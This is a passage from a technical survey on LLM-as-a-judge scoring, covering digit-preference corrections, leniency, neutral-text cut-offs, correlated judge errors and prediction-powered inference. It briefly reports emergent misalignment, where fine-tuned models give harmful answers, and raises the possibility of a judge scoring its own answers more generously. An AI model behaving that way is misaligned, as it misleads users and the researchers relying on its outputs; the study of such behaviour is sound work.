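This is the same as subtracting the log-probabilities for the empty input from the logits. The method has a weakness for sentiment, because "neutral" is a reasonable answer when there is no text, so the correction can remove a sensible judgement along with any preference for the digit. Suppose the model gives an empty review probabilities of .01, .04, .90, .04 and .01 for the ratings 1 to 5, and a truly neutral review .01, .08, .80, .10 and .01. After the correction, the probability of a 3 for the neutral review falls from .80 to .12.

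*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, August 2026) avoids this by asking the model for random numbers. If the model had no preference, every number on the scale would be equally likely. The researchers average the probabilities over ten wordings of the request and compute

$$B(k) = \ln U(k) - \ln P_{\text{random}}(k), \qquad \tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \lambda B)$$

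$U(k)$ is the uniform probability, .2 on a five-point scale, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The preference in the hotel example would give the digit 4 a probability of .333 and every other digit .167. $B$ would then be -0.51 for 4 and 0.18 for the others, and a $\lambda$ of 1 would restore the original distribution exactly.

This works only if the model has the same bias toward certain numbers when it rates texts as when it picks random numbers. To make the two situations more alike, Asato and colleagues also tried putting the rating instructions before the request for a random number. The table shows average rank correlations with human scores for five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The last column shows the results with the rating instructions added.

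| Task | No correction | Empty input | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | .130 | .156 | .138 |
| Coherence of summaries | .344 | .368 | .380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | .619 | .681 | .715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | .563 | .628 | .617 |

About four fifths of the large average gain on sentence similarity comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from .075 to .470. The average for the other four models rose from .755 to .776. Llama's initial correlation was near zero on a task the others handled well, which suggests that something was wrong with its readout, perhaps more than a preference for certain digits.

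The correction hardly helped with ratings of chatbot answers. Most models gave too many 3s on a scale from 0 to 4, but they rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. This is direct evidence that the numbers a model prefers when rating text can differ from those it prefers when picking a random number.

In practice, the method also needed human labels. The researchers chose $\lambda$ using between 208 and 1,500 labelled examples per task, which would be enough to fit an ordinary calibration instead. When they raised the upper limit on $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, the average correlation for summaries fell from .380 to .314, because the best setting on the labelled examples did not work as well on the test set. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance would require no labels, but the right strength would be unknown.

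Averaging scores from both directions of the scale needs no labels and no such setting. Kim and colleagues found that this average correlated better with human ratings than a single score did in 13 of 14 cases. The gains were small, such as from .394 to .408 for Gemma on SummEval. Much of the improvement may come from using two scores instead of one. They also compared the mixed average with an average of two usual scores and an average of two reversed scores, and it was not clearly better than both in any of 20 cases.

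Those comparisons measured rankings and choices between answers, which don't change if every score is too high by the same amount. Sentiment research could benefit most when estimating the average rating of a set of reviews, where a preference for high digits would make opinion look too positive. Averaging would remove that shift if the preferences simply add to the logits and are not too strong, but it would not correct a preference for 3 or for both ends of the scale.

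### Number preference or leniency

A model whose ratings are too high may favour high digits, or it may judge texts more generously than people do. Leniency belongs to the meaning of a rating, so it should survive reversal. A digit preference should change sides. Let $S$ be the average expected rating on the usual scale, $R$ the average on the reversed scale after remapping, and $H$ the average human rating of the same reviews. Then, approximately,

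$$\text{number preference} = \frac{S-R}{2}, \qquad \text{leniency} = \frac{S+R}{2} - H$$

If a model's ratings average 3.9 on the usual scale and 3.5 on the reversed scale (after converting them back), and human ratings average 3.4, then the preference for high digits adds about 0.2 points on the usual scale and leniency adds another 0.3. Reversing the scale is enough to estimate the preference for high digits, but estimating leniency also requires human ratings, since the reviews may really be positive.

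Psychological questionnaires use the same logic when they include some items that measure a trait directly and others that measure its opposite, so a respondent who always chooses high numbers gets contradictory results. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) calculates a trait score from each kind of item for 56 LLMs and takes half the gap between the two scores as the response bias. It concludes that this bias, rather than any stable trait, makes the models' answers appear consistent.

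The position of each label also has to vary independently of its number. If a rubric always runs from 1 to 5, the digit 5 is always last, so reversing the meanings doesn't show whether a model is biased toward the digit or its position. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which measures agreement with moral statements, inverts the numbers and the order of the labels, separately and together, and includes versions with only words. Using the same four combinations of numbering and order for sentiment would separate the two biases, and the words-only versions would show whether a tendency to rate reviews as positive remains without digits. The excess of negative emotion labels on Reddit comments can't come from a number preference, because the models chose words.

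Statistical models can separate these effects for individual ratings, provided the experiment varies them. Xu and colleagues fitted a model with separate terms for the text, the score and the position, but each number kept its meaning throughout, so a preference for the digit 4 and a tendency to find texts good would both appear in the term for the score. Choi and colleagues use a model from educational testing:

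$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha(\theta-\beta_k)\right)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the underlying quality of the text, or its positivity when the rating is for sentiment, $\beta_k$ is the threshold for a rating of at least $k$, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the rater distinguishes texts. A lenient rater has low thresholds for all ratings. A rater that favours 4 has an unusually wide gap between the thresholds for 4 and 5.

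They compared small edits to the prompt but did not reverse the scale. The method could be extended to test for number preference by fitting separate thresholds for each direction of the scale. Once the reversed ratings were mapped back to the original scale, the wide gap would move from 4 to 2 if the digit caused it and stay at 4 if the meaning did. The fit would also need human ratings of the same reviews, because otherwise low thresholds and very positive reviews would produce the same scores.

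## Can LLM ratings serve as the reference for evaluating a classifier?

LLM ratings can serve as reference labels if the LLM makes few mistakes compared with the difference a researcher wants to measure. Otherwise they can make a classifier look better or worse than it is, or rank two classifiers wrongly. A high correlation with human ratings doesn't rule this out, because the distortion depends on whether the LLM and the classifier make mistakes on the same texts.

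### How researchers use LLM ratings as a reference

A sentiment classifier sorts texts into classes such as positive and negative. A linear probe does the same with a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. A researcher needs reference labels to find out how often either is right, and an LLM can supply thousands of them cheaply.

The researcher can correlate the classifier's scores with the LLM's ratings, or split both into positive and negative at the midpoint and count how often they agree. The researcher can also use a ranking measure such as the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive text higher than a random negative one. The AUC requires a cut-off for the LLM's ratings, to decide which texts are positive, but not for the classifier's scores.

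Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4's labels as the reference for evaluating a classifier. They looked for a direction in the activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, that separates positive from negative words. They sampled words from web text and had GPT-4 label each one in context as positive, neutral or negative. Judged by these labels, the direction classified 78% to 89% of the words correctly, depending on how they had found it. But this accuracy covers only the highest and lowest 0.1% of activations. GPT-4 labelled most words in the wide middle range of activations neutral, and the researchers checked its labels only briefly by hand.

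*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Llama models and tested them against human labels in existing sets of film reviews. The best probes, in the middle layers, scored about 90%. The sets contain only positive and negative reviews, so they don't test neutral texts either.

Alignment researchers often use LLM ratings to decide whether a model has behaved badly. Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GPT-4o scores each answer for alignment and coherence. The researchers use a separate prompt to check whether the answer relates to the fine-tuning topic, comparing the log-probabilities of "1" (yes) and "0" (no). They count an answer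 as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and unrelated to that topic.

Token probabilities can also determine the score itself. The emergent-misalignment study mentioned earlier uses them to weight GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 100. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for personality traits and combines the scores with directions in the model's activations.

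Such scores still need a cut-off to count misaligned answers. Suppose a judge splits its probability evenly between 10 and 60. The weighted score is 35, so the answer always passes a cut-off of 30, but a sampled score would fall below it half the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that results in this field are sensitive to the choice of judge and thresholds.

Human checks of these judges can leave out scores near a cut-off. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. People compared pairs of texts, one that the judge had scored below 20 for a trait and one that it had scored above 70. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge recognizes clear cases, but not that it can correctly rank a text scored 45 against one scored 55.

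### Cut-offs and neutral texts

Splitting ratings at the midpoint of the scale can label neutral texts as positive or negative. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) uses LLM ratings from 1 to 10 for 10,889 literary sentences, and 41.5% of them have a 5. A split at the midpoint, 5.5, would label all of these negative. The table shows how three treatments change the labels, and how a useless classifier that calls every sentence negative would score.

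| Treatment of sentences rated 5 | Positive | Negative | Accuracy of always saying "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as negative | 28.2% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Count as positive | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Leave out | 48.3% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

The same concentration of ratings makes average errors look small. The study trains five sizes of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on the LLM's ratings. On the ten-point scale, the average absolute error on the test sentences was 0.84 points for the largest and 1.28 for the smallest. Predicting 5 for every sentence would do almost as well as the smallest model, with an average error of 1.32 on the full set.

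Leaving out neutral texts usually raises a classifier's score. If a classifier is right on 95% of the clear sentences in this collection and guesses on the neutral ones (those rated 5), its accuracy is 76% with the neutral sentences included and 95% without them. People also have trouble deciding which sentences are neutral. The two annotators of *NEPSEE* (2026), a set of Nepali sentences for testing sentiment classifiers, rarely disagreed about whether a sentence was positive or negative, but often about whether it was neutral. The developers removed 1,704 disputed sentences and acknowledge that scores on the rest are higher than they would be on the full set. They recommend reporting three-class accuracy, five-class accuracy, and a lenient five-class score that accepts either annotator's label when the two differ only in intensity.

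Dividing scores into more classes requires more cut-offs, each of which can be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), sentiment scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for product feedback were 88% to 94% accurate with three classes and 64% to 86% accurate with five. The paper suggests that unsuitable cut-offs may explain the drop.

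An LLM can also differ from people in which sentences it labels neutral. For *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2025), a physician and a colleague checked Mistral's labels on 90 sentences from clinical notes. The reported precision and recall imply that there were 30 sentences of each class and that Mistral labeled 50 of the 90 neutral. It labeled only 13 of the 30 positive sentences as positive. With Mistral's labels as the reference, a classifier that matched the people perfectly would have scored 67%. The researchers used only the negative labels in the rest of their analysis.

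Correlations avoid the cut-offs, but they can favour a different model from measures of error, as they did on EmoBank.

### Agreement when both make mistakes

Suppose there are only two classes, so the cut-off is not an issue. A classifier is right on 85% of texts and an LLM rater on 90%. Their agreement depends on how their errors overlap:

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Measured agreement |
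|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 76.5% | 1.5% | 78% |
| The rater errs only where the classifier does | 85% | 10% | 95% |
| They never err on the same text | 75% | 0% | 75% |

With two classes, two wrong labels are always the same label, so a shared error counts as agreement. If the classifier's error rate is $e_c$, the rater's is $e_r$, and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the texts, the agreement is

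$$A = 1 - e_c - e_r + 2s$$

The classifier's true accuracy is $1 - e_c$, so the measured accuracy is off by $2s - e_r$. It is too high if the classifier shares more than half of the rater's errors and too low if it shares less than half. The difference is at most the rater's error rate, here ten points. With three or more classes, the classifier and the rater can also give different wrong labels, which counts as disagreement.

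Errors shared with the rater can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. If a second classifier is right on only 80% of texts but shares all of the rater's errors, it agrees with the rater on 90% of them. The first classifier is right on 85%, but its errors are independent of the rater's, so it agrees on only 78% and seems much worse. Rating more texts doesn't help, because the proportion of shared errors stays the same.

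### Why LLMs make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two models' errors were more alike if the models came from the same company or shared an architecture. They were also more alike if both models were accurate, even after controlling for company and architecture.

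The researchers then used the best model from each company to judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it overrated those from its own company or family the most. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. LLM ratings are therefore least reliable as a reference for showing that a new classifier is more accurate than the LLM that produced them.

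Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two chatbot answers. The three models were right in 91% to 93% of cases, but the average correlation between their errors was .56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six leading models in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (.42) as between models from the same company (.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only .07.

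In the central example, the classifier is right on 85% of texts whatever the correlation, but its agreement with the rater would be about 80% at a correlation of .07, 87% at .42 and 90% at .56. So a large, recent classifier could score several points higher against the rater than a small one of the same accuracy. These correlations come from judging chatbot answers and may differ for sentiment.

The same problem affects checks in which several LLMs confirm each other's scores. *PERSONA* (2026), which adjusts personality traits through a model's activations, tests its trait scores with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds only small differences between them. But $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ provide only as much independent evidence as

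$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges would. For the three leading models tested by Hossain and colleagues, this is 1.4. Treating votes as independent also affects significance tests. In one category of questions, 28% of the comparisons based on 100 answer pairs were significant only because the test counted all ten judges' votes on each pair as separate evidence.

Some apparently shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. If an annotator misreads a review, two models that read it correctly will both seem wrong. Random mistakes of this kind had little effect in a test by Hossain and colleagues. Reversing up to 10% of the reference labels raised the average correlation in their main group of judges only from .21 to .23. But mistakes on ambiguous texts are not random. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that specialised decision models tend to err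 on the same texts. It lists disagreement between human raters, overly literal reading and shared training data as possible causes, but cannot separate their effects.

Another likely cause is reliance on the same emotive words. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) examines two classifiers that earlier work had tested on 255,446 comments with labels derived from VADER's word list. One reached 82% accuracy, which the paper notes is agreement with the word list, not with people. The two classifiers also agreed with each other on 88% of the comments, but this is no evidence that they were right.

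An LLM's rating depends on more than single words, so it probably shares fewer of these errors than a word list does. But if the LLM rates "Great, another delay" as positive, a classifier that counts positive words will score better on that sentence than one that recognizes the sarcasm. Probes can differ in the same way. In Tigges and colleagues' study, the activation for "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" was negative in the first layers and positive in later ones. A probe on an early layer would therefore score better than one on a later layer if the reference rated the word alone, and worse if it rated the whole phrase.

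### Length, authorship and dialect

A rater that is more accurate on some kinds of text than others can distort a comparison between classifiers, even if its errors are independent within each kind. Suppose an LLM is right on 96% of long reviews and 80% of short ones, and a test set has equal numbers of both. Classifier A is ten points better than Classifier B on short reviews and seven points worse on long ones, so it is 1.5 points better overall. If the rater is right with probability $q$, the measured difference is $2q-1$ times the true one. A's advantage on short reviews shrinks from ten points to 6.0 and B's on long reviews from seven to 6.4, so B appears 0.2 points better overall when the LLM's ratings are the reference.

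LLM sentiment ratings vary somewhat with text length. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025) compares reviews below and above 50 units of length. Overall accuracy was fairly stable, but accuracy for individual labels varied, most noticeably for short negative texts. Such ratings could therefore be hard to use for evaluating a classifier designed for brief complaints.

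Length can also shift the rating itself when LLMs judge quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o had almost no preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for length in cheap models and none in the leading ones. If an LLM used as the reference scored the sentiment of long reviews too high, a classifier with the same fault would look more accurate than it is. The Bridge method of Maia Polo and colleagues can test for this bias because it gives a p-value for the effect of each feature.

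A preference for model-written text matters when the test set contains such text, as in studies of misalignment. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) studies two models and uses one of them, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, to judge both. To validate the judge, the researchers had it and GPT-4.1-mini score a third model's answers for three of the study's 53 traits, and the results were similar. This shows that the judges agree on text that neither wrote, but not whether gpt-oss-20b scores its own answers more generously, which would distort the comparison between the two models.

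A sentiment classifier trained on an LLM's ratings has a similar advantage when the same LLM supplies the test labels. The classifier learns some of the LLM's errors, such as the excess of negative labels that three of four models gave Reddit comments, and the test counts those errors as correct. A classifier trained on human labels scores lower for avoiding them. The literary study trains and tests its BERT models on ratings from the same collection, so its results measure how well the models reproduce the LLM's ratings.

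Dialect can also make an LLM's ratings less accurate for some texts than for others. GPT-4o's ratings of Singapore English expressions matched those of local students much better when the prompt mentioned the dialect. Without that hint, the LLM could misread the slang, and a classifier trained on Singaporean texts could then score worse than a general one. The LLM might also rate sentences more negatively when they name a certain social group, and its ratings would then favour a classifier with the same bias. Researchers can check for this by swapping the group names in otherwise identical sentences and comparing the ratings.

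### Correcting the result with a hand-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many LLM labels with a few human ones. The LLM labels all the texts, people label a random sample, and the researcher uses the average difference on that sample to correct the result for the rest. To estimate a classifier's accuracy, let $L_i$ be 1 if the classifier agrees with the LLM on text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $H_i$ be the same for the human label. With $N$ texts that only the LLM has labelled and $n$ that people have labelled as well, the estimate is

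$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - L_j\right)$$

Suppose the classifier agrees with the LLM on 78% of 10,000 texts. On another 400 texts from the same collection, it agrees with the LLM on 314 (78.5%) and with the human labels on 342 (85.5%). The correction is the difference between these two rates, 7 points, and adding it to 78% gives an estimated accuracy of 85%.

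The method is unbiased if people label a random sample of the texts, even if the classifier shares the rater's errors. If people label only texts on which they easily agree, the correction will be wrong for the other texts. Each classifier also needs its own correction, because classifiers differ in how much their errors overlap with the rater's.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. In the notation used here, with $p$ for the expected agreement with the LLM and $\theta$ for the true accuracy, it is

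$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{e_r - (\theta - p)^2}{n}$$

The second term is usually much larger because $n$ is small, and it depends mainly on how often the rater is wrong. In the example, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the 400 human labels alone. Matching this precision without the LLM would take about 500 human labels, so the 10,000 LLM labels replace only about 100.

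The simple correction can even do harm. If the LLM in this example were right on 80% of texts, with independent errors, the combined estimate would be only as precise as 270 human labels. Discarding the LLM's labels and using the 400 human ones would be better. A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes briefly, prevents this by adjusting how much the LLM's labels count:

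$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j\right)$$

A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the simple method, and 0 uses only the human labels. The table shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision as the 400 labels combined with the LLM ratings, using the best weight for each case.

| Overlap of errors | Simple method | Best weight |
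|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 500 | 737 |
| The rater errs only where the classifier does | 555 | 561 |
| They never err on the same text | 523 | 815 |

With the best weight, shared errors therefore reduce the savings, although they make the uncorrected agreement look best.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. In the example, the limit doesn't apply because the rater is more accurate than the classifier, but two of the three savings with the best weight are still below one half.

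Lyu and colleagues measured the gain on two datasets of chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the texts. After they aligned Qwen2.5-7B with human ratings through its hidden states, the combined estimates were as precise as estimates from 38% to 39% more human labels. The unaligned model produced little or no gain and sometimes a loss. The 38% to 39% figure doesn't count the human labels used to train the alignment, but an aligned rater can be reused in many later evaluations.

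### Tests of whether an LLM may replace annotators

Another approach is to test whether the LLM is as good as a human annotator and, if it passes, use its labels without correction. The best-known test is the alt-test, introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the LLM agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. It is designed for at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts.

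Suppose three people rate a review 2, 4 and 5, and the LLM rates it 4. Without the first person, the remaining ratings are 4 and 5, and the LLM is closer to them than the 2 is. Without the second, the LLM and the missing person have the same rating, so both count as at least as good. Without the third, the LLM is closer again. Over all texts, $\rho_j^f$ is the share on which the LLM is at least as close as person $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which person $j$ is at least as close as the LLM. The LLM beats that person if a significance test supports

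$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows the LLM to be slightly worse than a person, because it costs less. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple comparisons.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed the test with one of four kinds of prompt. But with up to 24 combinations of model and prompt per dataset, some could pass by luck. A researcher should choose the combination on one set of texts and run the test on another.

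In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), three of whom designed the alt-test, criticise it for requiring the same annotators to label every text, which wasn't the case in 11 of their 20 datasets. Their new test repeatedly draws a random set of texts with three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the LLM's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The LLM passes if the replacement is very unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. In simulations where both tests wrongly accepted LLMs at the same rate, the new test accepted more of the LLMs that were better than the human annotators.

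The results are encouraging for sentiment. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with sentiment labels, human agreement was .72, so an LLM would pass the test if agreement stayed above about .69. All 11 LLMs passed, with agreement rising to between .77 and .79. Across all 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each case. None passed on hate speech or persuasion.

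An LLM can pass the test overall but fail it for one group of annotators. On DICES-350, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when the researchers pooled all annotators, but three of the four failed for Latinx annotators when the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately. Omar and colleagues also point out that their test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with people, and that it considers only one label per text, not a distribution of labels.

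Neither test uses the classifier's output, which is a more basic limitation when the LLM's labels will be used to evaluate that classifier. An LLM that is right on 90% of texts might well pass if the annotators are right on 88% each, but its agreement with the classifier in the central example could still be anything from 75% to 95%. Passing is a good reason to use the LLM as an additional annotator, but not to treat its labels as correct when two classifiers are a few points apart.

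### What would settle the question for a given classifier

Researchers should first settle the classes, the cut-offs and the treatment of neutral texts, and then have people label a random sample without seeing the LLM's ratings. For a single classifier, researchers can use this sample to estimate how far its uncorrected agreement with the LLM differs from its agreement with the human labels. With 400 labels and an LLM that is right on 90% of texts, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points. That is small enough to detect a distortion of five points or more, but not one of two points.

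People can compare two classifiers efficiently, without an LLM, by labelling only texts on which the classifiers disagree, because the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two binary classifiers, A and B, disagree on 1,200 of 10,000 texts. People label a random 300 of these, and A is right on 65%. Then A is better by $.12 \times (.65 - .35)$, or 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Labelling 300 texts drawn at random from the whole set would give a standard error of about 2.0 points.

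The same labels show whether the LLM would have been good enough. Suppose it agrees with A on 75% of the 1,200 texts, which gives A a lead of six points. Each LLM mistake changes the difference by two texts, because one classifier wrongly gains a correct answer and the other loses one. If the LLM is wrong on 20% of the texts, the lead can be off by at most 4.8 points, so A is ahead regardless of which texts the LLM got wrong. At 30%, the lead can be off by 7.2 points, so B may actually be ahead. Both limits are approximate because the LLM's error rate is estimated from a sample of 300 labels.

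Separate results for short texts, dialects, model-written texts and mentions of social groups would show whether the LLM is reliable enough for each. Texts on which people disagree need more annotators. If 60% of all readers would call a review positive and the rest negative, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it negative 35% of the time.

Researchers can reuse a random sample of human labels for a new classifier, as long as the kind of text stays the same. They only have to run the classifier on the labelled texts and recount the errors it shares with the LLM that supplies the reference. The recount is especially important if the classifier's developers trained it on that LLM's ratings.
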